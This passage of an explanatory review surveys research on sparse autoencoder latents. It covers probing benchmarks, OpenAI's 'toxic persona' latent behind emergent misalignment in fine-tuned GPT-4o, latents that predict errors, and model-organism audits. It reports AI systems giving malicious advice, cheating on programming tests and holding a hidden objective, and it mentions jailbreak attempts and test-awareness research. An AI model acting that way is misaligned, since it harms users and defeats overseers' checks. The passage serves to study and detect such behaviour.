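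### The same contest on 113 tasks

A single concept could be unrepresentative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this paper and the Google DeepMind project, so the studies are not fully independent.

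For each task, the researchers picked the latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them. They compared this approach with five standard methods that use the model's activity directly.

They imagined an engineer who picks a method for each task using separate validation texts, and asked whether adding latent-based classifiers to the options improved the final test score. They did this rather than count wins because anyone who tries many dictionaries and reports the best test result will find some wins by luck. With plenty of training data, the engineer would pick the latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly.

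The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour latents. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and randomly mislabelled up to half of the training examples. Latents did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, ordinary linear probes generally did better.

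To see why, the team looked at the labels of the latents behind three of these failures. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with test texts in a different language. Of the eight latents chosen, one was labelled "mentions of living rooms", but another was labelled as responding to objects and materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the latent that a language model judged most relevant, the score improved by 0.024 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score on a second task improved by 0.052. The third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, seemed to need all eight latents.

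So the search had picked up some irrelevant latents, and reading their labels helped to find them. But the gains were small, and dropping latents did not help every task. Under standard conditions, classifiers generally did better with more latents, as one would expect if most of these concepts have no single latent of their own. The main experiments looked only at the last token of each text, so they would have missed a latent that fired only on a relevant word earlier in the text.

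### A misaligned persona in GPT-4o

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used a different kind of search and produced the strongest case for a latent found by searching. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. For instance, after they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

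In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in eight subjects. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and had another model judge how many answers were malicious or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Then they looked for latents that had become more active.

| Step | Latents left |
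|---|---|
| Start with the dictionary for GPT-4o's middle layer | 2.1 million |
| Keep those whose average activity on the 44 questions rose most, across nine misaligned copies | 1,000 |
| Steer the original GPT-4o with each, and keep those that cause the most misaligned answers | 40 |
| Adjust the strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers are incoherent, and keep the strongest again | 10 |

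Each latent's number is its rank in the first search. Latent 10 had the largest effect. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and turning it down made the misaligned copies behave better.

The team named the latent only after this test. On ordinary text, its strongest activations were mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the tokens it promoted were about killing and attacks. In real chatbot conversations, it fired most strongly on offensive passages and on attempts to talk the model out of its rules. It fired more on attempts that asked the model to play a character than on other attempts, and its activation separated the two kinds of attempt with an accuracy score of 0.93. The team therefore called it the "toxic persona" latent rather than just a latent for toxic speech.

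The researchers searched 2.1 million latents and used the same 44 questions to choose and test them, so the measured effects on those questions are probably somewhat inflated. But the case also rests on results that don't depend on the questions. When the researchers turned the latent up in the original model, the model got better at predicting the text in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting nearly all the good advice. This plausibly explains why training on bad advice would strengthen the latent. A latent that had matched by luck would be very unlikely to show the same pattern.

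The latent was already more active when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code. The latent was also more active in a copy of the model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, although that copy gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

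Even so, this latent does not match the concept one to one. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcasm in fiction, and they also push the model towards bad behaviour. Their decoder directions are more alike than those of random latents but far from identical. Their effects also differ. Latent 10 led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a latent for satire did cause factual errors. No misaligned copy behaved quite like a model steered with any single latent. Calling the toxic persona latent "the cause of misalignment" would therefore go beyond the evidence.

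The label is also based mostly, as is usual, on the examples that activate the latent most strongly. But the comparisons between models use the latent's average activation over many tokens, and much of that average could come from weaker activations that nobody has described.

Controlling the models' behaviour did not require a latent either. Wang and colleagues discuss a parallel study in which researchers steered models in the same way with one vector, the average difference between a model's activity on misaligned and aligned answers. Such a vector has no example texts, whereas the latent's examples suggested an explanation that Wang and colleagues could test. They report making faster progress with latents than with simpler methods. They also acknowledge that the case was fairly easy, since they already knew what bad behaviour to look for, could reproduce it readily, and were comparing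 models before and after brief training.

### Latents that predict errors without correcting them

The OpenAI team could check that its latents affected the behaviour. Many searches test only whether latents predict a behaviour, and Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much difference that makes in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They looked for latents that predict when two small Gemma 3 models will get a multiple-choice question wrong.

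Classifiers using up to 1,000 latents at the last token of the prompt distinguished wrong answers from right ones moderately well, with an average accuracy score of 0.715. But many of the latents depended on details such as which letter marked the correct option or how the prompt was laid out. The team repeated the questions with reordered options and different layouts, and rejected latents that were especially sensitive to these changes or to the topic. Further filters for consistency and for a likely effect on the answer left 55 of more than 81,000 latents.

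One at a time, the researchers switched these latents off, set them to their average value or turned them up on the tokens of the question or the answer options.

| Latents changed | Interventions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 41,280 | 35 | 36 |
| Random | 28,545 | 8 | 13 |

The selected latents corrected 0.19 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for random latents, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. But the effect was small, and the selected latents made as many correct answers wrong as they corrected. On the last token of the prompt, they moved the model's preferences less than random latents did.

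A latent can predict errors by tracking something that accompanies them, such as the model's uncertainty. In this study, the latents predicted uncertainty better than they predicted the gap between the right answer and its closest rival. Changing a latent that only tracks uncertainty would not correct the answer. No latent could supply a fact the model never learned.

The team ran the same tests on latents chosen by HalluSAE, a method from earlier in 2026. These latents predicted errors slightly better and moved the model's preferences much more, but did not correct errors at a detectably higher rate. Of the 711 latents HalluSAE used, 95.5 per cent failed the team's check for sensitivity to format and topic. Because the check ranks latents against one another, some would fail however clean the dictionary was, but far fewer than this.

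### Latents as a source of hypotheses

A latent that makes a poor detector can still point to something worth checking. To compare two collections of text, a researcher can run both through a model, list the latents whose activity differs most and read their labels. If a label is about brackets, a short program can count the brackets. A wrong label then wastes only a few minutes, because the conclusion depends on the count. Smith's team found the formatting problem in its own data this way.

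*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper that Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite, gives advice that fits most of the results above. Linear probes usually did better than latents when researchers already had labelled examples. Latents were useful as a starting point when researchers didn't know what to look for, as with the OpenAI models.

But latents are not always the best source of suggestions. Kantamneni and colleagues also used them to look for irrelevant patterns and faulty data, and found that simple methods without an autoencoder could achieve similar results.

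Success also depends on the model being searched. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, then tested whether interpretability tools could reveal them. They got "little valid signal" from sparse autoencoders and left them out of the main comparison. They also describe an auditing game from 2025 in which teams uncovered a model's hidden objective, partly by inspecting its active latents. The other tools in their own study gave very different results depending on how the researchers had trained the quirk into the model, so success on one deliberately altered model is weak evidence that a tool will work on another.

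### A change of priorities at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of the results on harmful requests. They said their own negative result would not have been enough, but other groups had reported similar disappointments with detecting concepts, steering models and removing knowledge from them. They argued that if latents were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods.

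They still expected the method to help with exploring puzzling behaviour, and suggested that others study its faults instead of making further small improvements in reconstruction and sparsity. The company also released the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders that year.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes the team's broader shift away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work that it could check on present-day models, using measurable tasks linked to safety. One example Nanda gives is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.
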